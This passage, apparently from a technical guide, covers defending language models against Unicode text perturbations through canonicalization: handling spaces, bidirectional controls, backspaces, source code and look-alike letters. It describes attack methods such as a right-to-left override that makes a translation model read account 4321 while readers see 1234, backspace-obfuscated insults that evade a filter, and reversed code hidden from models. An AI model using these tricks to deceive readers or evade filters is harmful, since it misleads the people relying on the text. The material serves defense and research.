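A more selective filter would delete an invisible character only where it has no legitimate function. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026), a proposal to the Unicode Consortium, offers a possible definition of these cases. It responds to outside specifications that proposed hiding data in plain text with variation selectors. It calls a default-ignorable character "misplaced" if it cannot have a reasonable meaning where it stands. Examples are a tag outside a valid emoji sequence, a Hangul filler with no Korean letter beside it, two joiners in a row, and a variation selector that follows another selector.

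Under the proposal, software should display a misplaced character as a missing-glyph box instead of ignoring it. This would warn a human reader but would not change what a model receives. Constable (2026) announced in *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* that version 18.0 would clarify the rules for variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists new definitions and requirements for these selectors.

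A filter that deleted only misplaced characters would do less damage to emojis and to languages that need joiners, but it would not give full invariance. The proposal allows a variation selector after an ordinary letter even if the combination has no listed meaning, because a later version of Unicode may give it one. An attacker could therefore hide nine bytes in "therapist" by adding one selector after each letter, and none would count as misplaced. A single joiner between two Latin letters would not meet any of the proposed criteria for misplacement either.

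### Space characters

A space also leaves no mark on the screen, but it has width and separates words. Unicode lists spaces under a separate property, White_Space. They include the ordinary space (U+0020), the no-break space (U+00A0), which has the same width but prevents a line break, and fixed-width spaces for typesetting, such as the en space (U+2002) and the thin space (U+2009).

A canonicalizer must map these characters to an ordinary space rather than delete them. Deleting a no-break space between "now" and "here" would produce "nowhere". The two lists never conflict, because no character has both the White_Space and Default_Ignorable_Code_Point properties, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters*.

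NFKC does most of this mapping. It converts 15 of the 16 special spaces to U+0020, but leaves tabs, line breaks and the space of Ogham, an early Irish script, unchanged. A defender who wants to preserve paragraphs can map Unicode's line separator (U+2028) and paragraph separator (U+2029) to the line feed (U+000A) instead of to a space.

With this mapping, the model's answer no longer depends on which kind of space the attacker uses, but it can still depend on how many there are. Mady and colleagues also collapse white space. Reducing every run of spaces to a single space means that adding spaces to an existing gap has no effect, but it also destroys indentation, which has meaning in programming languages such as Python.

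No table can fully handle very narrow spaces. A reader may overlook a hair space (U+200A) inserted into "nowhere", but a hair space could also replace the ordinary space in "now here". Both edits produce the same string, "now" followed by a hair space and "here". A canonicalizer that guaranteed invariance to both would have to give "nowhere" and "now here" the same form, which in general means ignoring all spaces. The defender therefore has to choose between mapping the hair space to an ordinary space, which protects against replacement, and deleting it, which protects against insertion.

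The Hangul filler U+3164 presents the same choice, because it should display nothing but some software shows it as a wide blank. The choice is easier for the empty Braille cell, which normally has a visible width, so a defender can add it to the table by hand and map it to a space.

The lists can change between Unicode versions. The Unicode Consortium's *PropList-6.0.0.txt* (2010) includes the Mongolian vowel separator (U+180E) in White_Space, but the character has since moved to Cf and become default-ignorable. A program with the old data would map it to a space, and one with current data would delete it. Two parts of a system that use different versions can produce different canonical forms of the same text, so the defender should use one version of the data throughout.

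## Characters that reorder or erase what is displayed

A filter can safely delete an invisible character only if the remaining characters still match what the reader sees. Bidirectional controls reorder the displayed text, and characters such as backspace erase part of it, so deleting either kind leaves the model with different text from what the reader saw.

### How software decides the display order

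The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm turns the stored order of a text into its display order. Its specification (Goregaokar and Leroy, 2025) requires software to follow the algorithm when displaying Hebrew or Arabic. Letters have a strong direction and digits have a weak one. Spaces and most punctuation marks have no direction and usually take that of the surrounding text.

The software first chooses a direction for the whole paragraph. Unless a program sets the direction explicitly, the first strong character determines it. The invisible right-to-left mark (U+200F) counts as a strong character, so an attacker who puts one at the start of an English paragraph can make "Hello!" appear as "!Hello".

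The software then gives each character a number called its embedding level. Text at even levels runs left to right, and text at odd levels runs right to left. In an English paragraph, ordinary English is at level 0 and a Hebrew quotation is at level 1. If controls mark the quotation as a unit, an English name inside it is at level 2.

Finally, the software rearranges each line. Working from the highest level down to the lowest odd one, it reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above. In an example from Goregaokar and Leroy, where capitals stand for Hebrew or Arabic letters, the stored quotation is "car MEANS CAR." The word "car" is at level 2 and the rest is at level 1. Reversing level 2 gives "rac MEANS CAR.", and reversing everything from level 1 up gives ".RAC SNAEM car". The English word stays readable because it is reversed twice, while the rest now runs from right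 to left.

Twelve invisible controls let a writer change the result:

| Controls | Effect |
|---|---|
| Marks: U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Act like an invisible letter with a strong direction |
| Embeddings: U+202A, U+202B | Set a direction for the text that follows, but let each character keep its own |
| Overrides: U+202D, U+202E | Force every character that follows to run in one direction |
| U+202C | Ends the latest embedding or override |
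| Isolates: U+2066, U+2067, U+2068 | Set a direction for a passage and stop it from affecting the order of the text around it |
| U+2069 | Ends an isolate |

Overrides are meant for special cases such as part numbers that mix English letters, Hebrew letters and digits. Goregaokar and Leroy advise writers to avoid them wherever possible for security reasons.

### The account number

Boucher and colleagues gave an English-to-French translation system a sentence that displays as "Send money to account 1234". The stored text was "Send money to account ", then the right-to-left override U+202E, then 4321. The French translation gave the account number as 4321.

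The first letter, S, is Latin, so the paragraph runs from left to right and the words are at level 0. The override puts the four digits at level 1 and makes the software treat them as right-to-left letters, so it reverses them and 4321 appears as 1234. No closing control is necessary, because an override ends with its paragraph. The embedding U+202B would not work here, because digits under an embedding still count as a number, and numbers run from left to right even in Hebrew.

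When U+202E precedes the digits in "Send money to account 4321", the reader sees 1234. A filter based on Default_Ignorable_Code_Point deletes U+202E and leaves 4321, while the ordinary sentence with 1234 passes through unchanged. The two original texts look the same to a reader but have different canonical forms, so deleting the control does not make the model's answer invariant. It also gives the altered text the same canonical form as an honest request to pay account 4321, which looks different on the screen.

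A character table that keeps the digits distinct cannot fix this, whatever it maps U+202E to. When each digit maps to itself, the two results differ in length unless the table deletes the override, and if it does, one result ends in 1234 and the other in 4321.

An attacker can rearrange a text in many other ways. Boucher and colleagues describe a procedure that stores two neighboring characters in the wrong order and adds ten controls that swap them back on the screen. Nesting these swaps produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ stored versions of a text with n characters. The 26-character account sentence therefore has more than 33 million versions.

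### Computing the displayed order or refusing the text

One sound defense is to run the Bidirectional Algorithm, write out the characters in display order, and only then delete the controls. Boucher and colleagues recommend this as the more general solution. Both versions of the account sentence then end in 1234. All stored texts that display as the same sequence get the same canonical form, as the proof requires.

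This works only if the canonicalizer and the reader's software arrange the text in the same way. Both must use the same paragraph direction. The width of the window can matter too, because software breaks a paragraph into lines before reordering each one. Suppose an attacker stores U+202E followed by "dlrow olleh". On one line, this appears as "hello world". If a narrow window breaks the line at the space, "world" appears on the line above "hello". A canonicalizer does not usually know the width of the reader's window, so its guarantee has to assume a particular layout, such as one line per paragraph. Boucher and colleagues note that some programs handle certain sequences of controls differently.

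The other sound defense is to refuse the text. A service for English text can reject all twelve controls, right-to-left letters, and the digits used in Arabic writing. In a left-to-right paragraph, the remaining characters appear in the order they are stored, so the system never accepts two different orders that look the same.

A program that shows the text to the person submitting it can delete the controls from the display as well. The user would then see 4321, the number the model receives, and could correct it. This doesn't help when the text comes from someone else's document, where the reader may already have seen 1234.

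### bidiSkeleton

Rejecting only the controls is not enough if the system accepts Hebrew or Arabic, because ordinary letters from these scripts also reorder the text around them. Unicode Technical Standard #39, which Davis and Suignard edit, defines a function called bidiSkeleton that takes this into account when it compares two strings. Its inputs are a string and a paragraph direction, which can be left to right, right to left, or whatever the first strong character determines. The function has four steps:

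1. Put the characters in display order.
2. Move each combining mark, such as a Hebrew vowel point, back to its place after its letter, because the reversal put it in front.
3. Replace characters that the display mirrors. In right-to-left text, for example, software draws a stored > as <.
4. Compute the rest of the skeleton, which removes default-ignorable characters and replaces look-alikes.

Two strings are confusable in a given direction if bidiSkeleton produces the same result for both. The standard gives an example of two strings that contain no controls, and the table shows what happens to them in a left-to-right paragraph. Shin is a Hebrew letter, and the sin dot and the holam are marks attached to it.

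| Stage | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Latin A, 1, <, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, shin, holam, >, 1 |
| Display order | Latin A, 1, <, sin dot, shin | Greek Alpha, 1, >, holam, shin |
| Marks after letters | Latin A, 1, <, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, 1, >, shin, holam |
| Mirrored characters | Latin A, 1, <, shin, sin dot | Greek Alpha, 1, <, shin, holam |
| Look-alikes | Latin A, l, <, shin, dot above | Latin A, l, <, shin, dot above |

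In the second string, the > and the 1 join the Hebrew letter's right-to-left run, so the 1 appears next to the Alpha and the > is displayed as <. The two strings look different in a right-to-left paragraph, where the first appears from left to right as shin, >, A and 1, and the second as 1, <, shin and Alpha. A canonicalizer that assumes one paragraph direction therefore gives no guarantee for readers whose software uses the other.

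To save computation, Davis and Suignard allow a program to skip the reordering in a left-to-right paragraph if no character has one of the two right-to-left letter classes. A defender should not use this test on arbitrary text. The override U+202E has its own class, so the account sentence passes the test, and the program skips the reordering and gets 4321. The test also misses Arabic-Indic digits. Two numbers written in these digits and separated by a space swap places on the screen, even with no right-to-left letters nearby.

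Reordering also affects idempotence. The standard states that computing a skeleton twice gives the same result as computing it once. This is true of replacing look-alikes, but the reordering step reverses a Hebrew word the first time and restores it the second. The defense's guarantee still holds, but if two programs in a row both reorder the text, the second will undo part of the first's reordering.

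### Hebrew and Arabic

Giving a model text in displayed order works only if the text runs from left to right. Language models learn Hebrew and Arabic from text in stored order, which begins with the first letter of each word. The Hebrew word "shalom" is stored as shin, lamed, vav, mem. Read off the screen from left to right, it becomes mem, vav, lamed, shin, which is like giving an English reader "olleh" for "hello". Every Hebrew word in every honest message would be reversed in the same way.

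The reversed letters can spell something else. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) gives the example of an Arabic string that means "forbidden father". If a program forces the letters to run from left to right, the string looks like the word for "welcome" with badly joined letters. The problem affects many languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* refers to a list of 12 right-to-left scripts and more than 200 modern languages that use them.

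A narrower rule would undo only explicit overrides and leave everything else in stored order. In the account sentence, it would reverse the four digits after U+202E and delete the control character, giving 1234. A Hebrew sentence without overrides would reach the model unchanged.

| Treatment | Account sentence with override | Hebrew sentence without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the controls | Ends in 4321 | Stored order |
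| Compute the displayed order | Ends in 1234 | Letters reversed |
| Refuse texts with controls | Refused | Stored order |
| Undo overrides only | Ends in 1234 | Stored order |

A rule that covers only overrides guarantees less, because the other controls can also reorder text. Suppose an attacker stores "They won ", a right-to-left isolate (U+2067), "1 : 3" and the closing control U+2069. Each number keeps its own direction, but the isolated text runs from right to left, so the reader sees "They won 3 : 1". The rule would let this text through, and the model would receive "1 : 3" instead of the score the reader sees.

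A defender can close this gap for English by treating text differently depending on whether it contains right-to-left letters or Arabic digits. If it contains neither, the canonicalizer computes the full displayed order for a left-to-right paragraph, so all variants of the text get the same form, whichever controls the attacker uses. If it contains either, the canonicalizer keeps the stored order and rejects overrides, which honest writers rarely need. The guarantee is incomplete for these texts because isolates, marks and ordinary Hebrew letters can still make two stored orders look alike.

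Goregaokar and Leroy write that, under Unicode's own rules, programs should interpret the characters of such text in stored order, and directional controls should not affect how programs compare text or read numbers. A program that reads 4321 in the account sentence therefore follows the standard, even though the reader sees 1234.

### Backspace, delete and carriage return

Other characters can erase text from the display. A backspace (U+0008) removes the character before it, and the delete character (U+007F) can also remove a neighboring character. A carriage return (U+000D) moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so later text overwrites earlier text. For example, if the stored text is "Hello " followed by a carriage return and "Goodbye World", the display can show only "Goodbye World".

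Boucher and colleagues hid extra letters in an insult that they sent to a filter for abusive comments. With ⌫ for a backspace, the stored text was:

You ak⌫re aq⌫ A⌫coward and a fov⌫J⌫ol.

Where software applies the backspaces, a reader sees "You are a coward and a fool." If a filter deletes only the backspaces, the injected letters remain and the model receives "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol." Different injected letters would produce a different string. A filter based on Default_Ignorable_Code_Point would leave both the letters and the backspaces in place.

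A canonicalizer can instead carry out the backspaces itself. It copies the text one character at a time and, whenever it reaches a backspace, deletes the last character in the copy. A letter followed by a backspace leaves the copy unchanged, so an attacker can insert any number of these pairs without affecting the result. This procedure turns the text above into the ordinary sentence.

A canonicalizer that carries out deletions is sound only if the reader's software also erases the characters. Boucher and colleagues describe deletions as generally platform independent, but the effect depends on which program displays the text. A terminal usually carries out a backspace that a Python program prints, while many other programs ignore it or draw a symbol. An attacker can exploit the difference by storing "do not ", four backspaces and "pay". A program that ignores backspaces shows "do not pay",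 but the canonicalizer passes "do pay" to the model.

Refusing texts with backspace or delete characters avoids having to guess what the reader saw. Boucher and colleagues suspect that these characters have few legitimate uses in a model's input, so this rule should block few legitimate texts. They suggest either carrying out the deletions or showing a warning.

Carriage returns need more care, because Windows text files normally end each line with a carriage return and a line feed (U+000A). A canonicalizer can first replace each such pair with a single line feed. It can then reject any remaining carriage return, or convert it to a line feed if the system must also accept files from old programs that used a carriage return alone as a line break. Conversion protects readers only if their software also starts a new line at a carriage return. If the text is "Hello", a carriage return, and then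 "Goodbye World", a terminal that overwrites the line would show the reader only "Goodbye World", while the model would also receive "Hello".

Defenders can use garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, to generate prompts with reorderings and backspace pairs, then use them to look for mistakes in a canonicalizer.

### Source code

A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, reads characters in stored order, but a human reviewer sees them in display order. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson showed that an attacker can use this difference to hide a vulnerability from reviewers. The attacker puts bidirectional controls in comments and quoted text, where most compilers accept them, and the harmful program's characters are then displayed in a different order that looks harmless. The danger is greatest for open-source projects such as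 operating systems, which rely on human reviewers to catch malicious contributions from volunteers.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* applied the same idea to GPT models. It placed reversed code between override characters, so a person would see the code in the correct order while the model received it backwards.

In Unicode Technical Standard #55, Leroy and Davis show that an attacker doesn't need an override. In the programming language Rust, << shifts a number's bits left and >> shifts them right. With right-to-left marks around it, a stored << appears as >>, so the reviewer sees a shift in the wrong direction. Another example, in the language Ada, contains no controls. A loop seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from alef to tav, but the stored range goes from tav to alef, which Ada treats as empty, so the loop never runs.

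For this reason, Leroy and Davis advise against banning the controls, which also help display legitimate code correctly. They recommend that editors divide code into units, such as names, operators and the contents of comments, and apply the Bidirectional Algorithm to each unit separately. The units then stay in a consistent order even when one contains Hebrew. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has used almost the same method since version 1.66.

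Code also appears in emails and terminals, which do not detect where its units begin and end. Leroy and Davis therefore describe a tool that removes unnecessary marks and inserts the ones that keep the units in order, without changing what the program does. The tool can also warn when the effect of a control extends beyond its unit. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the website for the Trojan Source research, recommends that editors and code repositories show the controls as symbols or display a warning.

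A model that reviews code should receive it in stored order, because that is the program the computer will run. A canonicalizer that converted the code to displayed order would give the model the harmless-looking version and hide the attack from it too. The account sentence needs the opposite treatment, because what the reader sees is what matters there.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that a person supervising an AI coding tool may approve a command with administrator rights that differs from the command on the screen. Canonicalizing the model's input does not prevent this, because it is the person who is misled. The tool has to make the controls visible in the approval window or refuse to run a command that contains them.

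## Mapping look-alike letters to one letter

Deleting invisible characters and settling the display order still leaves a Cyrillic а in "paypal". To replace it with a Latin a, a canonicalizer needs a table of look-alike letters. Unicode publishes one for comparing names, but it garbles ordinary English, so a defender must change some of the replacements before using it on a model's input.

### What NFKC merges and what it leaves

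NFKC turns fullwidth letters and styled mathematical letters into plain ones, but leaves Cyrillic а distinct from Latin a. The table shows five example spellings of "Circle" from Davis and Suignard. Its last column gives the skeleton that Unicode Technical Standard #39 uses to compare strings.

| Spelling | Characters | After NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin letters | Circle | Circle |
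| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Mathematical letters | Circle | Circle |
| Сirсlе | Three Latin and three Cyrillic letters | unchanged | Circle |
| СігсӀе | Cyrillic letters | unchanged | Circle |
| Circ1e | Latin letters and the digit 1 | unchanged | Circle |

In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the developer paultendo counted about 1,400 entries in Unicode's table that map a single character to a Latin letter. NFKC already maps about 766 of these characters to the same letter as the table and leaves about 613 unchanged. It gives a different result for the other 31. For example, NFKC turns the long s into s, while the table maps it to f.

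### The file confusables.txt

The table is a text file, confusables.txt, with entries for about 6,565 characters according to paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A typical line begins:

0441 ; 0063 ; MA

This maps Cyrillic с (U+0441) to Latin c (U+0063). The letters MA are left over from an older format and no longer mean anything.

The replacement, called the character's prototype, consists of one or more symbols, each representing a class of look-alikes. For example, the prototype of the joined letter œ is o followed by e. A character without an entry is its own prototype.

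Davis and Suignard report that the data came partly from Erik van der Poel and Mark Davis, who each ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies, some of them native speakers of languages with other writing systems, added their own lists. The compilers then dropped every pair that was always visibly different at common sizes.

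If X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, the table treats X and Z as confusable too. For instance, it maps Coptic ⲥ to Latin c because ⲥ looks like the Greek symbol ϲ, which looks like c. This chaining also merges some letters that most readers can tell apart, such as unaccented ı and i, because the two look the same under an acute accent.

Davis and Suignard accept that this sometimes makes the test too inclusive. They mention a finer method that measures how close two characters are, but reject it because it would be too slow and need too much data. A canonicalizer has to merge whole chains of look-alikes anyway, and the table already does this.

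### The four steps of a skeleton

The standard's name for the core of the computation is internalSkeleton. In the full test, it follows the reordering steps of bidiSkeleton. It has four steps:

1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Remove every character that has the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Suppose a message appears as "Pay Tom 110 at the café". An attacker has used a Cyrillic а in "Pay" and inserted a zero-width space before the m in "Tom". The é is the single code point U+00E9.

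| Step | What changes | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | é becomes e and U+0301 | Pаy To[U+200B]m 110 at the café |
| Removal | The zero-width space disappears | Pаy Tom 110 at the café |
| Prototypes | Cyrillic а becomes a, m becomes rn, 1 becomes l, 0 becomes O | Pay Torn llO at the café |
| NFD again | Nothing | Pay Torn llO at the café |

The last step matters when a replacement puts the marks on a letter out of order. For example, the table turns the Hebrew sin dot into an ordinary dot above. If the letter also has a dot below, Unicode sorts the sin dot before it but the ordinary dot above after it, so the software has to sort the marks again.

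The honest message and the attacker's have the same skeleton, so the test finds them confusable. But that skeleton also differs from the honest message, because the table has entries for a few ordinary ASCII characters. In a worked example in the standard, the digit 1 becomes l, and paultendo reports that 0 becomes O. *Class SpoofChecker*, from the documentation of the Unicode text library ICU (International Components for Unicode), gives an example involving m, in which "1orern" has the same skeleton as "lorem".

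The table has to expand m into rn rather than merge rn into m. Software looks up one character at a time, so it can replace an m with two letters but cannot recognize the pair rn.

### Why a skeleton is not for reading

Capital I also becomes l, according to paultendo. An ordinary sentence can therefore change in many places:

In 2010 I paid him 110 dollars for a modem.

ln 2OlO l paid hirn llO dollars for a rnodern.

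A person can still guess what the second line means, mostly because it looks like the first, but a model can't use that resemblance. It receives a capital O and lowercase l's in place of digits, and its tokenizer has to split "hirn" and "rnodern" into fragments. Messages from honest users would then contain the same kind of rare fragments that make look-alike attacks work.

This mapping erases some distinctions between ordinary strings. The words "modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern", so the model could tell them apart only by context. The number 111, the Roman numeral III and the word "Ill" all become "lll".

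None of this harms a comparison, which only checks whether two skeletons are equal. "Tom" can become "Torn" as long as the same mapping applies to both strings, and a false match usually causes nothing worse than an unnecessary warning. Davis and Suignard compare a skeleton to a hash code, which programs compute for internal use and never show to anyone. They warn that a skeleton can look like a hodgepodge of different scripts, and that programs should definitely not use it to normalize identifiers.

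A model that took skeletons as input would still have the full guarantee. The only problem is that skeletons don't preserve the original text faithfully, and a defender can reduce this problem by choosing different replacements.

### Choosing the replacement letters

The first choice is which look-alikes to merge. Unicode's intentional.txt, which is shorter than confusables.txt, lists characters that a type designer would probably draw identically within one typeface. IANA, the organization that keeps the internet's registries of names and numbers, has a list of homoglyphs across scripts that marks Latin a and c as identical to Cyrillic а and с. Using a shorter list alters fewer legitimate texts, but the guarantee then covers fewer look-alikes.

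Within each group of look-alikes, the best replacement is the character that appeared most often in the model's training data. For an English model this is nearly always the Latin letter, and for a Russian model the Cyrillic one. The Python library translit lets the programmer choose the target script. Its *Confusable Detection* lists about 2,063 mappings to Latin and about 1,369 to Cyrillic. With Cyrillic as the target, the library can repair Russian text in which someone has planted Latin letters.

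Characters with no counterpart in the target script pass through translit unchanged, which leaves a gap in the guarantee. Greek Γ and Cyrillic Г look the same, but neither looks like a Latin letter, so a map to Latin leaves both in place and the model receives two different strings. The defender can close the gap by mapping both letters to one of them.

A service that handles several languages may want to choose a target script for each text. It cannot safely choose the script with the most letters, because an attacker controls the count. Davis and Suignard give the example of the English word "scope" and its all-Cyrillic look-alike, "ѕсоре". Software that counted letters would map the first to Latin and the second to Cyrillic, so the two would still not match.

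The software must choose the target alphabet based on something the permitted edits cannot change. It can count only letters that have no look-alike in the other alphabet, such as Latin f and Cyrillic ж. Every variant of a text then has the same counts and gets the same target. A text without any such letters, like "scope", needs a fixed default. With that default, the guarantee holds for every listed replacement, even though different texts can have different targets.

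### Keeping ASCII fixed

For English, the most useful rule is to map every ASCII character to itself, so that numbers, unaccented letters and common punctuation reach the model unchanged. In the proof's notation, c(x) = x for an ordinary ASCII text x, so the protected system gives the same answer as the unprotected model. On such texts, its robust accuracy against the listed edits therefore equals the unprotected model's standard accuracy.

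The drawback is that the model's answer can now change when l is swapped for I or 1, O for 0, or m for rn. The fraudulent address paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the l, would reach the model unchanged.

The defender also has to split groups that contain several ASCII characters, because each non-ASCII member needs exactly one replacement. For example, the group containing l also includes I and 1, along with styled versions of all three and look-alikes from other scripts. Mathematical bold 𝐈 can map to I, while the Cyrillic palochka (Ӏ), which looks like both I and l, could map to either.

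Suppose the defender maps palochka to l. Replacing any number of l's with palochkas has no effect on the model's input, so the guarantee holds for that edit. If the attacker replaces a capital I with a palochka, the model receives l instead of I, and its answer may change. But the attacker could have done the same by typing l. If every listed look-alike has an ASCII replacement, the attacker can do nothing with these characters that couldn't be done with an ordinary English keyboard.

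For a short text, the defender can check the remaining variants one by one. In "I paid 110", the I and each 1 have three possible spellings and the 0 has two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 versions. If the model gives all 54 the same answer, no listed look-alike can change that answer. Each additional l, I or 1 triples the number of versions, and each O or 0 doubles it, so the method soon becomes too slow for longer texts.

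Another option is to leave ASCII characters unchanged in the model's input and compute skeletons separately. A spam filter could compare the skeleton of each web address in a message with the skeletons of well-known addresses. It would detect that paypaI.com resembles paypal.com, while the model would still receive ordinary English.

### Case and accents

A map needs separate entries for capital and small letters, because Cyrillic Н looks like Latin H but small н does not look like h. The skeleton keeps capitals and small letters apart, and a map for general use should too. Converting everything to lowercase would also make the model's answer independent of capitalization, but readers can usually see changes in capitalization, and lowercasing would erase the difference between "US" and "us". That loss may be acceptable in a spam filter but probably not in a translation system.

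Whether to map accented letters to plain ones depends more on the reader. Davis and Suignard point out that an accented letter may look like the plain one to people who do not know what the accent means. An English reader may overlook the dot under the "ạ" in "pạypal", which a Vietnamese reader would notice at once.

To protect against added accents, the canonicalizer can convert the text to NFD and delete all combining marks. An attacker can then add any number of marks without affecting the answer. English text loses little, but Spanish "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus). Letters such as ł, ø and đ survive the deletion because Unicode does not treat them as a letter plus a mark, so the table needs entries for them.

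A defender who keeps accents should check which ones the table merges. For example, the Rust programming language's documentation lists Ě, with a pointed caron, and Ĕ, with a rounded breve, as a confusable pair. A map for model input can leave out such entries, but its guarantee then doesn't cover swaps between the two marks.

A narrower rule would delete only marks that a reader cannot see. For example, a dot above (U+0307) after an ordinary i disappears into the letter's own dot. ICU has a check that flags this mark after i, j, l and their dotless forms, and after characters whose prototype ends in one of these. A canonicalizer could delete the mark in the same places.

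| Choice | The answer cannot depend on | The answer can still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Full skeleton | Any replacement in the table | Unlisted look-alikes |
| ASCII fixed | Swaps between an ASCII character and the look-alikes assigned to it | l, I or 1; O or 0; m or rn |
| Keep case | Look-alikes of the same letter in the same case | Capitalization |
| Convert to lowercase | Capitalization as well | Unlisted look-alikes |
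| Keep accents, but normalize | How the writer encoded an accented letter | Added, removed or exchanged accents |
| Remove accents | Any number of combining marks | Letters such as ø, unless the table lists them |

### Training and testing the model

Training the model cannot break the guarantee, but it affects how often the guaranteed answer is right.

If the defender cannot retrain the model, the map should change honest text as little as possible. The defender can run the model on the same ordinary texts with and without the map and compare the scores. If the map leaves ASCII unchanged, plain English messages in ASCII would give identical results in both runs, so the test set also needs names with accents, foreign words, mathematical symbols and whatever else real users send.

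If the defender trains the model, the training texts and the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary should go through the same map. The model could then learn that "hirn" means "him", so a harsher map would do less damage. But where the map removes a distinction, such as the one between "modem" and "modern", the model could only guess from the surrounding words.

The map has to stay the same while the model is in use. Davis and Suignard warn that a new version of the data may give a character a different prototype, and ICU advises programmers to compute skeletons when they need them rather than store them permanently. A program that compares two strings can safely switch to a new map if it recomputes both skeletons. But a trained model would receive text unlike what it learned from, so the defender should test it again, and perhaps retrain it, before adopting a new map.

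### How existing tools use the table

Most existing tools use the table as its editors intended, to compare names or flag suspicious ones. With ICU, a program can compute the skeletons of a list of words once and then check whether the skeleton of each new string is among them. ICU's documentation suggests this check for web addresses and for catching attempts to evade a filter for offensive words.

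ICU can also flag strings that mix scripts. Its recommended setting lets Latin appear with most other scripts, but not with Cyrillic, Greek or Cherokee, because these contain many look-alikes. This catches "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, but not the Cyrillic version of "scope", because it uses only one script.

Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, uses skeletons to protect popular websites. According to *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, the browser removes the accents from a domain name, computes its skeleton and compares it with the skeletons of top domains. If one matches, as with googlé.com, the address bar shows the name in punycode, an ASCII encoding that makes the deception obvious.

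*Add checks against spoofing attempt at top domains*, by the Google developer jungshik, proposed this check with a list of 10,000 domains. It also extended Unicode's data by adding entries for ł, ø and đ, mapping к, ĸ and κ to k, and mapping п to n. These additions suit a browser that protects a fixed list of names, but a map for model input would need a separate decision on each, since п and n are easy to tell apart in many fonts.

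The Rust compiler computes the skeleton of every name in a package and reports any two different names with the same skeleton. It also compares names with the language's keywords, according to Rust's *CONFUSABLE_IDENTS*. Rust's *non ascii idents.rs* makes this report a warning by default, so the program still compiles.

A published Rust version of the skeleton function, *confusable detection.rs*, converts the text to NFD, replaces characters with their prototypes and converts the result to NFD again. It does not remove default-ignorable characters, so anyone who reuses it in a canonicalizer has to delete invisible characters separately. The Ruby library *Unicode::Confusable* performs all four steps, including this removal, but does not support reordering right-to-left text.

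The Python library confusable_homoglyphs looks up each character in data from confusables.txt without normalizing the text first, according to paultendo. A copy of its documentation hosted by DragonFly BSD gives the example "Alloρ", which the library flags as dangerous because it mixes scripts and the Greek ρ could pass for a p. The website sign-up package django-registration uses the library to reject dangerous user names and email addresses.

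Some projects have changed the table because it merges too many characters. The chat server Ergo uses skeletons to stop users from impersonating each other, but it has a variant without the entry for m to reduce false matches. paultendo also reports that the developer of libu8ident, a library that checks names in C and C++ programs, called the default list "extremely buggy". By the developer's count, the list needs at least seven manual exceptions for ASCII and twelve for Greek.

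The translit library is the closest fit for model input because it replaces look-alikes and returns readable text. For example, it turns "Неllo Wоrld", written with some Cyrillic letters, into the Latin "Hello World". Its suggested method for search indexes is to combine this replacement with NFKC and remove case differences. Its tables come from version 17.0.0 of the Unicode data, while the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) provides version 18.0.0.

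The library does not report "Hello" as confusable, even though l has the look-alikes I and 1. Before putting translit or a similar tool in front of a model, a defender should run a sentence such as "In 2010 I paid him 110 dollars for a modem" through it and make sure nothing changes.

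## The order of the steps and their place in the system

A canonicalizer usually runs several steps in a row, such as deleting invisible characters, normalizing and replacing look-alikes. Even if every step is correct, the sequence can give two variants of a text different forms, because a later step can create a difference that only an earlier step would have removed.

### Three spellings of é

Suppose an attacker stores é as an e, a zero-width space and a combining acute accent. NFC cannot join the letter and the accent while the zero-width space stands between them. If a filter deletes the space afterwards, the model receives two code points, but an ordinary é gives it one. Deleting first avoids the problem:

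| Stored text | NFC, then deletion | Deletion, then NFC |
|---|---|---|
| U+00E9 | U+00E9 | U+00E9 |
| U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+00E9 |
| U+0065 U+200B U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |

The proof's condition applies to the whole chain of steps. For steps s₁ to sₖ, the canonicalizer is c(x) = sₖ(…s₂(s₁(x))…), and c(x) must equal c(z) whenever one permitted edit turns x into z. After each step, the two texts must either be identical or differ only in ways that the remaining steps remove. In the middle column, the texts end up with different code point sequences for é, which NFC would merge, but NFC has already run.

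The table that replaces look-alikes has to run after decomposition and before composition. Cyrillic ӓ (U+04D3) is a single character, so a table that lists only plain а would miss it unless it was decomposed first. Composition has to come afterward because Unicode has no single code point for Cyrillic а with an acute accent, and NFC leaves that pair as two characters. If the table then changes the letter to Latin a, the result is still two characters and differs from an ordinary á, which is one code point.

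This order works:

1. Delete the listed invisible characters.
2. Convert the text to NFKD.
3. Replace each listed look-alike letter.
4. Convert the text to NFC.

The proof takes one permitted edit at a time. Step 1 removes any difference caused by inserting a listed invisible character, and step 2 removes any difference caused by replacing a character with an equivalent spelling. If the attacker swaps one letter for a listed look-alike, the two texts still differ only in that letter after step 2, because step 2 never sorts an accent past a letter. Step 3 then removes that difference. In every case, step 4 receives the same string for both texts. A defender who wants to keep superscripts can use NFD in step 2, but the table then needs its own entries for fullwidth and mathematical letters.

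The proof fails if the table also replaces accents, as Unicode's does. Suppose a Hebrew letter carries an acute accent followed by a dot above. These two marks have the same class, so normalization keeps their order. If an attacker replaces the dot above with the Hebrew sin dot, normalization sorts the sin dot before the acute. The table then turns the sin dot into a dot above, leaving the two marks in the opposite order from the original. A defender can avoid this by allowing replacements only between marks of the same class.

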